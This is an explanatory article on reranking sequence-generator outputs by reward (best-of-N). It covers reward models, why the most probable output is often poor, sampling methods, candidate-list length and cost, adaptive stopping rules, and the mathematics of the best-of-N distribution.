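# Reranking generated sequences by reward: the argmax rule and weighted sums of several rewards

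## Candidates, rewards and the argmax rule

Reranking is a method for choosing one output from several that a trained model has produced for the same input. The model is a sequence generator. It takes an input $x$, such as a French sentence or a question, and builds an output $y$ one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of the whole output is the product of these:

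$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already generated. If the system samples each token from these probabilities, ten runs on one input will usually yield ten different outputs, some better than others. Reranking scores these outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The method matured in machine translation, and people who work with large language models mostly know it as best-of-N sampling.

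### The procedure

The generator produces $N$ outputs for the input, which make up the candidate list $\mathcal{Y}$. A reward function $r(x, y)$ then gives each candidate a number, higher meaning better. Finally the system returns the candidate with the highest number. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evaluation Models from Large Language Models for Sequence Generation*, state this last step as a formula, which with the input written out reads

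$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} r(x, y)$$

The argmax is the candidate at which the score is largest, as distinct from the largest score itself. When there are $J$ rewards, each gets a weight $w_j$ and the system maximises the total:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j \, r_j(x, y)$$

With several rewards the winner depends on their scales as well as on the weights. Nothing in either formula touches the generator's parameters.

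A small case shows the single-reward rule at work. The French sentence "Il m'a posé un lapin" means "He stood me up", though word for word it has someone placing a rabbit. Suppose a generator returns four translations, with these invented scores:

| Candidate | Log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| He put a rabbit on me. | −3.1 | 0.22 |
| He stood me up. | −6.4 | 0.91 |
| He left me a rabbit. | −4.0 | 0.18 |
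| He did not come to our meeting. | −9.7 | 0.74 |

The maximum reward is 0.91 and the argmax is "He stood me up", so the user sees that sentence. With a single reward function, only the order of the candidates affects the choice. The margin over the runner-up doesn't matter, and adding 10 to all four rewards or doubling them would not change the result. The rule can only choose from the candidates on the list, so if the generator had produced only the first and third rows, the user would have seen a sentence about a rabbit.

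### What can serve as a reward

The reward can be any function that turns an input and an output into a number, which is the method's main convenience. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in their survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, describe the reward as a proxy for how acceptable the output is to the user, which usually nobody can measure directly.

The reward that needs the least extra computation is the generator's own log-probability, which the generator computes anyway. With this reward, the argmax rule would pick the first row in the table above.

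A program can also score answers with rules or tests, giving 1 if an answer obeys a length limit or a piece of code passes its unit tests, and 0 otherwise. It can also check an answer against a known solution, which is usually available when people build training data but rarely when a user asks something new.

Traditional translation metrics have a similar problem. BLEU, the best known, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation, which is not available at generation time. Quality-estimation metrics instead score the candidate using only the source sentence. A widely used one is CometKiwi, a neural network trained on human judgements of translations.

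CometKiwi is thus close to a learned reward model, the last and most common kind of reward. Learned reward models are often the only practical choice for open-ended tasks such as summarising or answering questions.

### How a reward model gets its scores

Developers usually start with a pretrained language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small one that outputs a single number for the whole text. They then train the network on judgements, which come in two main forms.

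If the judgements are ratings, say one to five stars, training is ordinary regression. With $l$ for the rating that a labeller gave to output $y$, the loss is the mean squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rating}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x, y) - l\right)^2\right]$$

BLEURT, a translation metric that compares a candidate with a reference, is a regression model of this type. The labels can also come from a model. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT assign the star ratings, then trained much smaller models, of 125 and 355 million parameters, on them.

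If the judgements are comparisons, a labeller sees two outputs for one input and picks the better. Here developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss from it. Every item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that item $a$ beats item $b$ is $a$'s share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives

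$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_a)}}{e^{r(x, y_a)} + e^{r(x, y_b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way. A lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

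$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)\right]$$

with $y_c$ for the chosen output and $y_r$ for the rejected one.

Only the difference between two scores enters this loss, and both scores belong to the same input. So take any function $c(x)$ that depends on the input alone and add it to every score:

$$\big[r(x, y_c) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x, y_r) + c(x)\big] = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

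The constant cancels, so the loss does not change. Comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to a separate constant for each input. In a trained reward model, these constants come from the architecture and incidental details of training.

Adding a constant to every score for the same input does not affect reranking, because all candidates on a list share their input and the argmax stays the same. The constant does matter when scores are compared across inputs. A summary that scores 2.0 for one article may be worse than one that scores 0.5 for another, so a rule such as "reject everything below 1" has no consistent meaning. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, but this single shift for the whole dataset does not determine the constants for individual inputs.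 Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that practitioners either normalise the scores in some way or read them only as rankings.

Labellers could also compare outputs across prompts, which would fix the prompts' constants relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not limit comparisons to a single prompt.

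The pairwise loss does fix the scale of the scores. Doubling every score would turn that 73% into 88%, which would change the loss. Training on ratings fixes both the scale and the constant, and so does training on the right-or-wrong labels that Lambert describes for reasoning tasks. With those labels, the network learns the probability that an answer is correct.

Researchers have not settled whether ratings or comparisons make better training data. Wang and colleagues got closer agreement with human judgement from ratings, but their labeller was a language model. Stiennon and colleagues used human labellers and chose comparisons.

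### Why the most probable output is often not the best

Reranking would be unnecessary if the generator's own probabilities ranked outputs well. Developers train generators to make human-written text probable, so it seems natural to return the most probable output, a rule called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. Listing every output to find the most probable one is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. The standard approximation is beam search, which builds outputs from left to right and keeps only the few most probable partial outputs at each step.

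In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find a translation model's most probable German output for each of 2,169 English sentences. Their search drops a partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of a complete translation already found. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, while beam search, keeping ten partial translations at each step, scored 30.3. Beam search produced usable translations because it failed to find the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences.

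Length explains only part of this. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, which favors short outputs, and for source sentences of more than 40 tokens the empty translation almost always had the highest probability. Even when Stahlberg and Byrne divided each log-probability by the length of the output, exact search produced translations of about the right length but scored slightly below the best beam search result.

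The other part of the explanation is that a sentence has one empty translation but many acceptable full ones, which split the probability between them. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 random samples per sentence from their own models. On news text, for German and English, the distinct translations among those samples covered on average less than a tenth of the total probability. For Nepali and Sinhala, where training data were scarce, they covered less than a hundredth. Even the most probable output can be very rare. The empty output appeared for some sentences, but only about once in 1,000 samples.

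Stahlberg and Byrne attribute the failure to the model, which does not account for whether a translation conveys the source, while Eikema and Aziz attribute it to the decision rule and argue that the distribution as a whole is reasonably good. Their best evidence is also the best argument for reranking. They let an oracle with access to the human reference pick the best of a set of samples, and in most settings fewer than 30 samples were enough to match or beat beam search. No real system has that oracle, so the result shows that the samples contain good translations, but not that a reward function will find them.

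Human translations also show that a model's probability is a poor guide to quality once the outputs are all fairly probable. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021), professional translators marked errors in English-to-German translations. Human translations had an average log-probability of −38.0 under the model and an error score of 0.388, while beam search output had a log-probability of −11.5 and an error score of 2.030, more than five times as high. From German into English, the beam search output was slightly better than the human translation (0.345 against 0.447) and still much more probable, so low probability does not indicate high quality either.

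Log-probability is also a poor guide to the quality of summaries. Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of outputs from models they had trained on human feedback, and log-probability under their supervised models matched the labellers' preferences at most 50% of the time, no better than chance. Their reward models were only modestly better, at 62%.

The most probable output is a weak choice for large language models too. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, found that beam search with a 7-billion-parameter translation model did worse than picking the best of just ten samples with a CometKiwi model, even when they scored the results with a different metric. They then trained the generator so that its log-probabilities rose and fell with quality scores. After that, beam search did about as well as picking the best of 100 samples. The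 weakness thus comes from how developers usually train generators, and different training can remove much of it.

### From n-best lists to best-of-N

Reranking is older than neural translation. Statistical translation systems, the previous generation, could produce an n-best list of the translations their search had ranked highest, and researchers rescored the list with features too slow or too global to use during the search. Early neural systems relied on beam search alone. Interest in reranking revived around 2020, when, as Eikema and Aziz report, Naskar and colleagues trained a model to rerank 100 samples per sentence and gained up to 3 BLEU points over beam search.

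In the same year Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N on summaries as a simple way to test the effect of selecting more strongly on a given reward. A year later it was the main method in *WebGPT*, a question-answering system by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021). Their language model searched the web and wrote answers with references, and a reward model picked one answer out of 4, 16 or 64. Human judges preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. By 2022 translation researchers were calling selection with learned metrics "quality-aware decoding". According to Lambert, related techniques are now often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

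Reranking and best-of-N are two names for the same procedure. Quality-aware decoding is a broader term. *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) counts both reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding, which returns the candidate most similar on average to the others, as forms of it.

The term "rejection sampling" is ambiguous. In statistics, it means drawing from an easy distribution and accepting or rejecting each draw by a test to obtain samples from a harder distribution. Best-of-N has no such test and always returns exactly one candidate, yet Nakano and colleagues use the two names interchangeably. Lambert reserves "rejection sampling" for a training method in which developers select the top outputs as in best-of-N, then fine-tune the generator on them. *BrowserAgent* (2025), a paper on web-browsing agents, uses the clearer label "rejection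 sampling fine-tuning" for that method. When a paper uses only the term "rejection sampling", readers need to check whether the generator's parameters changed after selection.

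## Generating the candidates and choosing how many

Reranking can only choose from the generated candidates, so its results depend on whether they include a good one and whether the reward function scores it highest. Generating more candidates makes a good one more likely but takes more time and computation.

### The oracle ceiling

The oracle ceiling of a list is the quality of its truly best candidate, the one an oracle would pick. If $q(x, y)$ is the true quality of an output, then whatever candidate $\hat{y}$ a real reward function selects,

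$$q(x, \hat{y}) \le \max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} q(x, y)$$

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the ceiling has a simple formula. Suppose each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. One sample is wrong with probability $1 - p$, and all $N$ are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that the list contains at least one right answer is therefore

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each sample is independently right with probability $p = 0.1$, ten samples have a 65% chance of including a right answer. Reaching 95% takes 29 samples, or 299 if $p = 0.01$. This chance is the ceiling on reranking accuracy, and benchmarks report it as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is right.

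The $p$ in the formula applies to a single input, so using a test set's average accuracy instead overestimates the ceiling on reranked accuracy. Suppose a generator answers half the questions correctly 20% of the time and never answers the other half correctly. Its average accuracy is 10%, for which the formula gives a ceiling of 96% with 30 samples, but the actual ceiling is about 50%.

A real reward function usually falls short of the ceiling. Suppose $p$ is 0.1 and the reward is a test that accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. The system returns one of the accepted answers at random. Of all accepted answers, $0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05)$, or 69%, are right, and no number of samples can raise that share:

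| Candidates | Oracle ceiling | Right answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% |
| 30 | 96% | 68% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% |

Past 30 candidates, only a better test would help this system.

### How the sampling method shapes the list

Ten copies of one translation have the same ceiling as a single copy, so the candidates need to differ as well as be good. Beam search does badly on this count, because its surviving outputs are often near-duplicates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a remedy called diverse beam search. It divides the partial outputs into groups and lowers a token's score if earlier groups have already chosen it:

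$$\text{score}_g(y_t) = \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \lambda \sum_{g' < g} \Delta(y_t, Y_{g'})$$

Here $\Delta$ measures the overlap with an earlier group's tokens, $Y_{g'}$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The candidates do differ, but a strong penalty can make each of them worse. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search.

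Most candidate lists now come from sampling. Plain sampling draws each token from the generator's probabilities, while the common variants change those probabilities before each draw. Temperature sampling raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature $T$ below 1 shifts probability toward likely tokens and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.9 to 0.95. Epsilon sampling drops every token whose probability is below a small number $\epsilon$.

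To see the difference, take the words "She put the kettle on the" and suppose the generator gives four plausible next tokens 96% of the probability. Another 4,000 tokens share the remaining 4% equally. The probabilities are invented:

| Method | stove | hob | table | floor | 4,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 86.5% | 9.6% | 3.5% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
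| Temperature 1.5 | 21.8% | 10.5% | 7.4% | 3.6% | 56.8% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.9 | 65.2% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.005 | 62.5% | 20.8% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 0 |

Candidates go wrong when they draw the odd tokens in the last column. With a 4% chance of an odd token at every step, 56% of 20-token outputs contain at least one. At temperature 1.5, more than half the draws are odd tokens, so people rarely use a high temperature without also cutting off the unlikely tokens. Top-k is a crude way to do that because it always keeps $k$ tokens. With $k = 50$ it would keep 46 of the odd tokens here, but at a step with 200 reasonable continuations it would discard 150 of them. Nucleus and epsilon sampling keep a number of tokens that varies with the generator's confidence.

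Raising the sampling temperature makes candidates more diverse but can lower their quality. *DiffSampling* (2025) tested nucleus sampling on summaries at several temperatures. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the summaries' difference from the greedy output (built by always taking the most probable token) from 0.30 to 0.41, while one of the two quality scores fell only from 0.22 to 0.21. At 2.0, the difference reached 0.78, but that quality score fell to 0.10. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also found that higher temperatures made solutions to school maths problems more varied but produced more outlier answers.

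Such comparisons cover a few methods at a time, on different models and tasks, so they don't establish one best method for reranking. The best method also depends on what the list is for. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) used lists of ten candidates to estimate a model's uncertainty, and plain beam search beat both diverse beam search and temperature sampling.

These sampling methods all draw each candidate independently. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) instead had large language models produce candidates sequentially, by sending the prompt "Please translate again for a better version" after each translation and keeping the earlier attempts in the context. They then used a CometKiwi model to choose among up to 30 translations, generated either sequentially or independently. With short lists, the sequential candidates gave better results on every metric. With long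 lists, the metrics disagreed, and human annotators found the sequential choices more fluent and better in style but the independent ones more accurate. Wu and colleagues suspect that the source sentence loses influence as old attempts accumulate in the prompt. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) cites these results as the reason for using sequential sampling. A practical drawback is that the candidates can't be generated in parallel, because each attempt depends on the ones before it.

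### How much longer lists improve translations

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, measured the effect of list length on a large scale. They took five Qwen2.5 models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and sampled 1,024 translations of each text in the WMT24 test sets, using nucleus sampling at temperature 1.0. A CometKiwi model made the selection from lists of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 candidates, and different metrics judged the result. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators also rated 50 texts per model:

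| Generator | Mean rating, one sample | Mean rating, best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The human reference translations averaged 73.5. Every model improved, and the small ones improved most. The 3-billion-parameter model with 1,024 candidates beat a single sample from the 14-billion-parameter model but did not beat one from the 32-billion-parameter model. With only 50 texts, gaps of less than a point, such as 69.8 against 69.4, are weak evidence of a real difference.

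Most of the gain came from the first few candidates. In the English-to-Chinese results that Tan and colleagues report for four of the models, the first eight candidates brought between 56% and 72% of the improvement that 1,024 brought on XCOMET, a learned metric. Scores on the learned metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates on the six language pairs with plentiful training data. BLEU peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. The human ratings confirm that 1,024 candidates are better than one, but they don't show where the benefit ends, because the annotators saw no lists of intermediate length.

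For English to Icelandic, where the generators were weak, longer candidate lists lowered BLEU for every model except the largest. Many translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, and the learned metrics, including the one used for selection, did not penalise this.

Long inputs are also harder to rerank. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) found that choosing between two translations of a whole document raised BLEURT scores by 2.00 points, and choosing among 32 raised them by 5.09, but the gains shrank as documents grew longer. One reason may be that the oracle ceiling is lower for long documents. If a generator translates each sentence well 80% of the time, independently, only 11% of its ten-sentence documents are good throughout, and reranking whole documents cannot combine good sentences from different candidates.

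These averages hide large differences between inputs. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, drew 1,024 candidates per sentence by epsilon sampling, with $\epsilon = 0.005$. They used four models of up to 8 billion parameters and 960 test items, translated from English into Spanish, Russian and German. A CometKiwi model selected, and COMET, a metric that does use a reference, judged the selection. By repeatedly drawing smaller lists from the 1,024, they estimated the expected quality $Q_i(n)$ of sentence $i$ with $n$ candidates. The sentence's total gain is

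$$G_i = Q_i(1024) - Q_i(1)$$

and its saturation point is the shortest list that secures 95% of that gain:

$$N_i^{.95} = \min\{\, n : Q_i(n) \ge Q_i(1) + 0.95\, G_i \,\}$$

For TowerPlus-2B, a small translation model, about 60% of sentences had reached their saturation point at 128 candidates, and the other 40% were still improving. Those further improvements may be too small for a user to notice, because the saturation point is defined relative to each sentence's total gain, and a sentence with a tiny total gain can take hundreds of candidates to reach 95% of it.

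Ideally, a system would predict each sentence's saturation point and generate only that many candidates, but Garcia Gilabert and colleagues found this prediction very hard. The generator's uncertainty while producing one greedy translation correlated moderately with the total gain from reranking (0.35 to 0.43, depending on the model), but hardly at all with the saturation point (0.00 to 0.08). So it is easier to tell which sentences will benefit from more candidates than how many they need.

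### What a list costs

A list of $N$ candidates takes $N$ generations, plus $N$ scorings for each reward. Tan and colleagues estimate the computation by counting about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Extended to $J$ rewards, their formula is

$$C \approx 2 M (P + N T) + 2 N \sum_{j=1}^{J} m_j S_j$$

where $M$ is the generator's number of parameters, $P$ the length of the prompt and $T$ the average length of an output. Reward model $j$ has $m_j$ parameters and reads $S_j$ tokens per candidate. The prompt length appears only once in the generation cost, because the generator processes the prompt once and reuses the result for all $N$ outputs.

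This explains a result that looks wrong at first. Eight samples from the 14-billion model roughly matched one from the 72-billion model on several metrics, and Tan and colleagues put the break-even at 8 to 16 samples, with slightly less computation. Eight times 14 is well over 72, but the small model also reads the prompt far more cheaply. Leaving out the scoring cost, eight samples from it need less computation whenever

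$$14(P + 8T) < 72(P + T)$$

which holds if the prompt is at least about 0.7 times as long as the output. The smaller model also needs about 28 GB of memory rather than more than 100. In most other comparisons, though, the larger model gave better quality for the same computation.

In practice, generation often takes nearly all the time. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, found that generating 512 translations took 53.5 seconds per text, while choosing among them took 1.4 seconds. They used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which compares every candidate with every other, so scoring each candidate once with a similar-sized metric should take even less time. A reward model as large as the generator, or several rewards, would increase the share of time spent on scoring. Some methods reduce the amount of scoring. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues mention one by Cheng and colleagues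 (2025) that decides step by step which candidates are worth scoring, though it doesn't reduce generation time.

A user's waiting time depends on how many candidates the server can generate at once. If it can generate all $N$ in parallel, the user waits only for the longest one. If the server is full, some candidates have to queue, and the wait grows toward the sum of all $N$ generation times.

### Setting N for each input

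The simplest way to save computation is to choose one good $N$ for the whole task. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Frauen, 2026) estimates from logged samples how well each $N$ would perform. A developer can then choose the $N$ with the highest estimate, or the $N$ with the highest cautious estimate of improvement over the plain generator. The cautious rule is meant to avoid choosing an $N$ that makes the outputs worse.

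QUIT, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, instead decides during generation. In their main setting it works as follows:

1. Generate eight candidates, score them, and note the best score so far.
2. Repeat until there are eight such notes, which takes 64 candidates.
3. If the highest and lowest of the eight notes differ by no more than 0.001, stop and return the best candidate.
4. Otherwise start a new set of eight notes, and continue up to a limit of 512 candidates.

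Across three models and 19 language pairs, reranking with QUIT ran 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast as reranking all 512 candidates. Most quality scores were close to those from the full reranking. The clearest losses came with Qwen3, a general-purpose model, on the harder WMT25 test set, where the MetricX error score rose from 10.10 to 10.54. Checking after every four notes gave speedups of about 8 to 9 times, with larger losses in quality.

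QUIT adapts to the input less than it appears to. If candidates are independent and no two scores tie, each of the first 64 is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the best was among the first eight, so that all eight notes are equal, is therefore 8/64. For the second set of notes, which runs from 72 to 128 candidates, the chance is 72/128. A version that stopped only when the best score stayed exactly the same would draw about 154 candidates on average, whether the sentence was easy or hard, and would be about 3.3 times as fast as using the full list. The measured speedups are only a little higher. QUIT can respond to the sentence only through duplicate candidates and the 0.001 tolerance, which would need resetting for a reward with a different scale.

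A test by Chen and colleagues fits this interpretation. They measured how well QUIT's signal ranked cases by the change in quality that stopping would cause, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For reranking, the score averaged about 0.16.

Another approach stops sampling when the expected gain from one more candidate no longer justifies the extra computation. To estimate that gain, *BEACON* (2025) keeps a running estimate of how rewards are distributed for the current prompt. LAND, by Oostermeijer and Jones (2026), starts from reward distributions fitted on other prompts. According to *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* by Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), LAND stops when the expected improvement drops below a threshold chosen to hit a target average number of candidates.

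The arithmetic is easiest if each reward becomes a percentile $u$, the share of fresh samples that it would beat. Fresh samples are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and when the best so far is at $u$, the expected gain from one more is

$$\int_u^1 (v - u)\, dv = \frac{(1-u)^2}{2}$$

If each candidate generated subtracts 0.001 from the final percentile, generation should stop once a candidate passes 0.955. This takes 22 draws on average, and the chosen candidate's average percentile is 0.978. With a fixed number of candidates, reaching the same average takes about 44, because generation continues even when an early candidate is excellent.

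Drawing one candidate at a time is slow, however, since 22 draws in a row can take 22 times as long as 22 in parallel. Jacobson and colleagues therefore allow at most two batches:

1. Generate and score a first batch, and record how long this took.
2. Estimate the percentile $u$ of its best candidate, using the batch's rewards and a model fitted on other prompts.
3. For each possible size $N_2$ of a second batch, compute the expected gain

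$$\text{EI}(u, N_2) = \frac{N_2}{N_2 + 1} - u + \frac{u^{N_2+1}}{N_2+1}$$

4. Subtract a price per candidate and a price per second of expected waiting, which the first batch's time helps to predict.
5. Draw the second batch at the most profitable size if the result is positive. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the best candidate in the first batch has a percentile of 0.90, and ten more candidates would raise that by 0.038 on average. The penalty is 0.0003 per candidate and 0.003 per second. If the second batch takes five seconds, its total penalty is 0.018, so it is worth drawing. If the first batch took 40 seconds and the second would too, the time penalty alone is 0.12. The system stops, because even a perfect candidate could add only 0.10.

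Jacobson and colleagues tested the rule by simulation, using stored rewards from four language models and three reward models, with invented waiting times. When waiting carried no penalty, the rule matched the quality of a fixed list of 40 candidates while using 10% fewer. Perfect knowledge of the percentiles would have saved 25%, and drawing candidates one at a time would have saved nearly half. When waiting was heavily penalized and grew in proportion to batch size, the rule reduced the combined penalty for candidates and waiting by 28%, while a version that ignored the first batch's time reduced it by 10%. When the waiting penalty was equally heavy but did not depend on batch size, the rule saved nothing, because one large batch was already the best plan. Nobody has shown how the rule performs on a live server.

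### Dropping candidates before they are finished

A system can also start many candidates and abandon the weak ones partway. Jacobson and colleagues describe two such methods. One of them, Speculative Rejection (Sun and colleagues, 2024), scores the partial outputs, predicts the final rewards from those scores, and drops the candidates with the lowest predictions. If a system starts 64 candidates and drops half of them a quarter of the way through, it generates the equivalent of 40 full outputs.

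The saving depends on how well an early score predicts the final one. A solution that starts clumsily but ends correctly may be discarded, and a reward model trained on complete texts may score partial ones inaccurately.

ST-BoN (Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the generator's internal activations early in each candidate, instead of using partial rewards, and finishes only the candidate that agrees most with the others. This avoids most of the computation needed for generation, but the choice no longer depends on a reward function, so a rare and excellent candidate is unlikely to be finished.

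## What taking the argmax does to the output distribution

Best-of-N is random, so running it twice on the same input may return two different outputs. It has its own probability distribution over outputs, which shifts toward high scores as $N$ grows. For a single reward and independent samples, this distribution has an exact formula.

### The best-of-N distribution

Take one input and let $p(y)$ be the generator's probability of output $y$. Assume for now that no two outputs have the same reward. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution as follows:

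1. Lay all possible outputs along a line from 0 to 1 in rising order of reward, and give each a stretch as long as its probability. Output $y$ then occupies the stretch from $F^-(y)$ to $F(y)$.
2. Sampling from the generator amounts to picking a random point on the line and returning the output found there.
3. Rewards rise to the right, so the best of $N$ samples is the output at the rightmost of $N$ random points.
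4. One point falls to the left of position $t$ with probability $t$, and all $N$ do so with probability $t^N$.
5. The rightmost point therefore lands in the stretch of $y$ with probability

$$p_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Suppose a generator can produce only three outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards rising in that order. The values of $F$ are then 0.5, 0.8 and 1. With four candidates, A is selected only if all four are A, which has probability $0.5^4 = 0.0625$. B is selected with probability $0.8^4 - 0.5^4 = 0.3471$, and C with probability $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.5904$.

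| N | A (lowest reward) | B | C (highest reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.3000 | 0.2000 |
| 2 | 0.2500 | 0.3900 | 0.3600 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.3471 | 0.5904 |
| 16 | under 0.0001 | 0.0281 | 0.9719 |

B first gains probability at A's expense and then loses it to C. With enough candidates, only the top output survives.

An output $y$ can win only if it is among the $N$ candidates, which happens with probability at most $N p(y)$. Best-of-N therefore never makes any output more than $N$ times as likely as before. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this limit in its proofs. In the example, four candidates make C 2.95 times as likely.

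Real generators have a vast number of possible outputs, most of them very rare. The formula then simplifies to the version that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, work with:

$$p_N(y) \approx N\, F(y)^{N-1}\, p(y)$$

The argmax rule returns $y$ when one of the $N$ candidates is $y$ and the other $N - 1$ score lower. With $N = 4$, an output with the median reward becomes half as likely as in a single sample, since $4 \times 0.5^3 = 0.5$, while outputs above the 63rd percentile become more likely. This threshold rises to the 83rd percentile with 16 candidates and the 99.3rd with 1,000.

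*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) derives a lower bound on the probability of a text under best-of-N by applying the same reasoning to toxicity scores, where lower is better. The bound is easy to compute but leaves out the factor $N$, so it is about $N$ times too low when ties are rare.

### Ties

Many rewards do produce ties. A unit test, for example, gives every working program the same score. $F(y)$ then counts all the outputs that tie with $y$ and $F^-(y)$ counts none of them, so $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$ is the probability that the winner comes from the tied group. If the system picks at random among tied candidates, the outputs in the group keep their original proportions:

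$$p_N(y) = \frac{p(y)}{F(y) - F^-(y)} \left[F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N\right]$$

If B and C had tied in the example, one of them would be selected with probability 0.9375 at $N = 4$, with B accounting for 0.5625 and C for 0.3750. Other tie-breaking rules change the split. For example, returning the tied candidate with the highest log-probability would favor B.

### Only the order of the scores matters

$F$ and $F^-$ depend only on how the outputs rank by score, so any strictly increasing transformation of a single reward, such as doubling it or adding a constant, leaves the distribution unchanged. Scores of −2, 0.5 and 3 lead to the same choice as their exponentials (0.14, 1.65 and 20.1) or their sigmoids (0.12, 0.62 and 0.95). The transformation can differ from one input to the next. With several rewards, transforming one of them can change the distribution, because it changes that reward's influence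 on the sum.

The transformation has to be strictly increasing. Rounding scores to whole numbers or capping them at a maximum creates ties between outputs that had different rewards. A sigmoid can also create ties unintentionally, because in standard double-precision arithmetic it maps rewards of 40 and 50 to exactly 1.

Reranking by argmax depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of a reward model's errors is a poor measure of its value for reranking. Sriraman and Block point out that multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the mean squared error but not which output is selected. They instead measure how often the proxy reward and the true reward disagree about which of two sampled outputs is better.

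*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that taking the argmax of a proxy with perfect pairwise accuracy works as well as taking the argmax of the true reward. Such a proxy ranks every candidate list exactly as the true reward does, so its argmax is always a truly best candidate, even if its scores for good and bad outputs differ by only a millionth.

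That tiny margin would matter in training. When Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, a perfectly accurate reward with small differences between scores improved it more slowly than less accurate rewards with larger differences. Their learned reward models were also far from perfectly accurate. On pairs of outputs from that model, they agreed with a stronger reward model, which stood in for the true reward, only 59% to 66% of the time.

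### How often the winner beats a single sample

The win rate is the probability that the best-of-N output scores higher than one fresh sample from the generator, with a tie counting as half a win. Imagine drawing $N + 1$ samples and setting one aside as the opponent. Without ties, each is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent comes out on top with probability $1/(N+1)$. The win rate is therefore

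$$W_N = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

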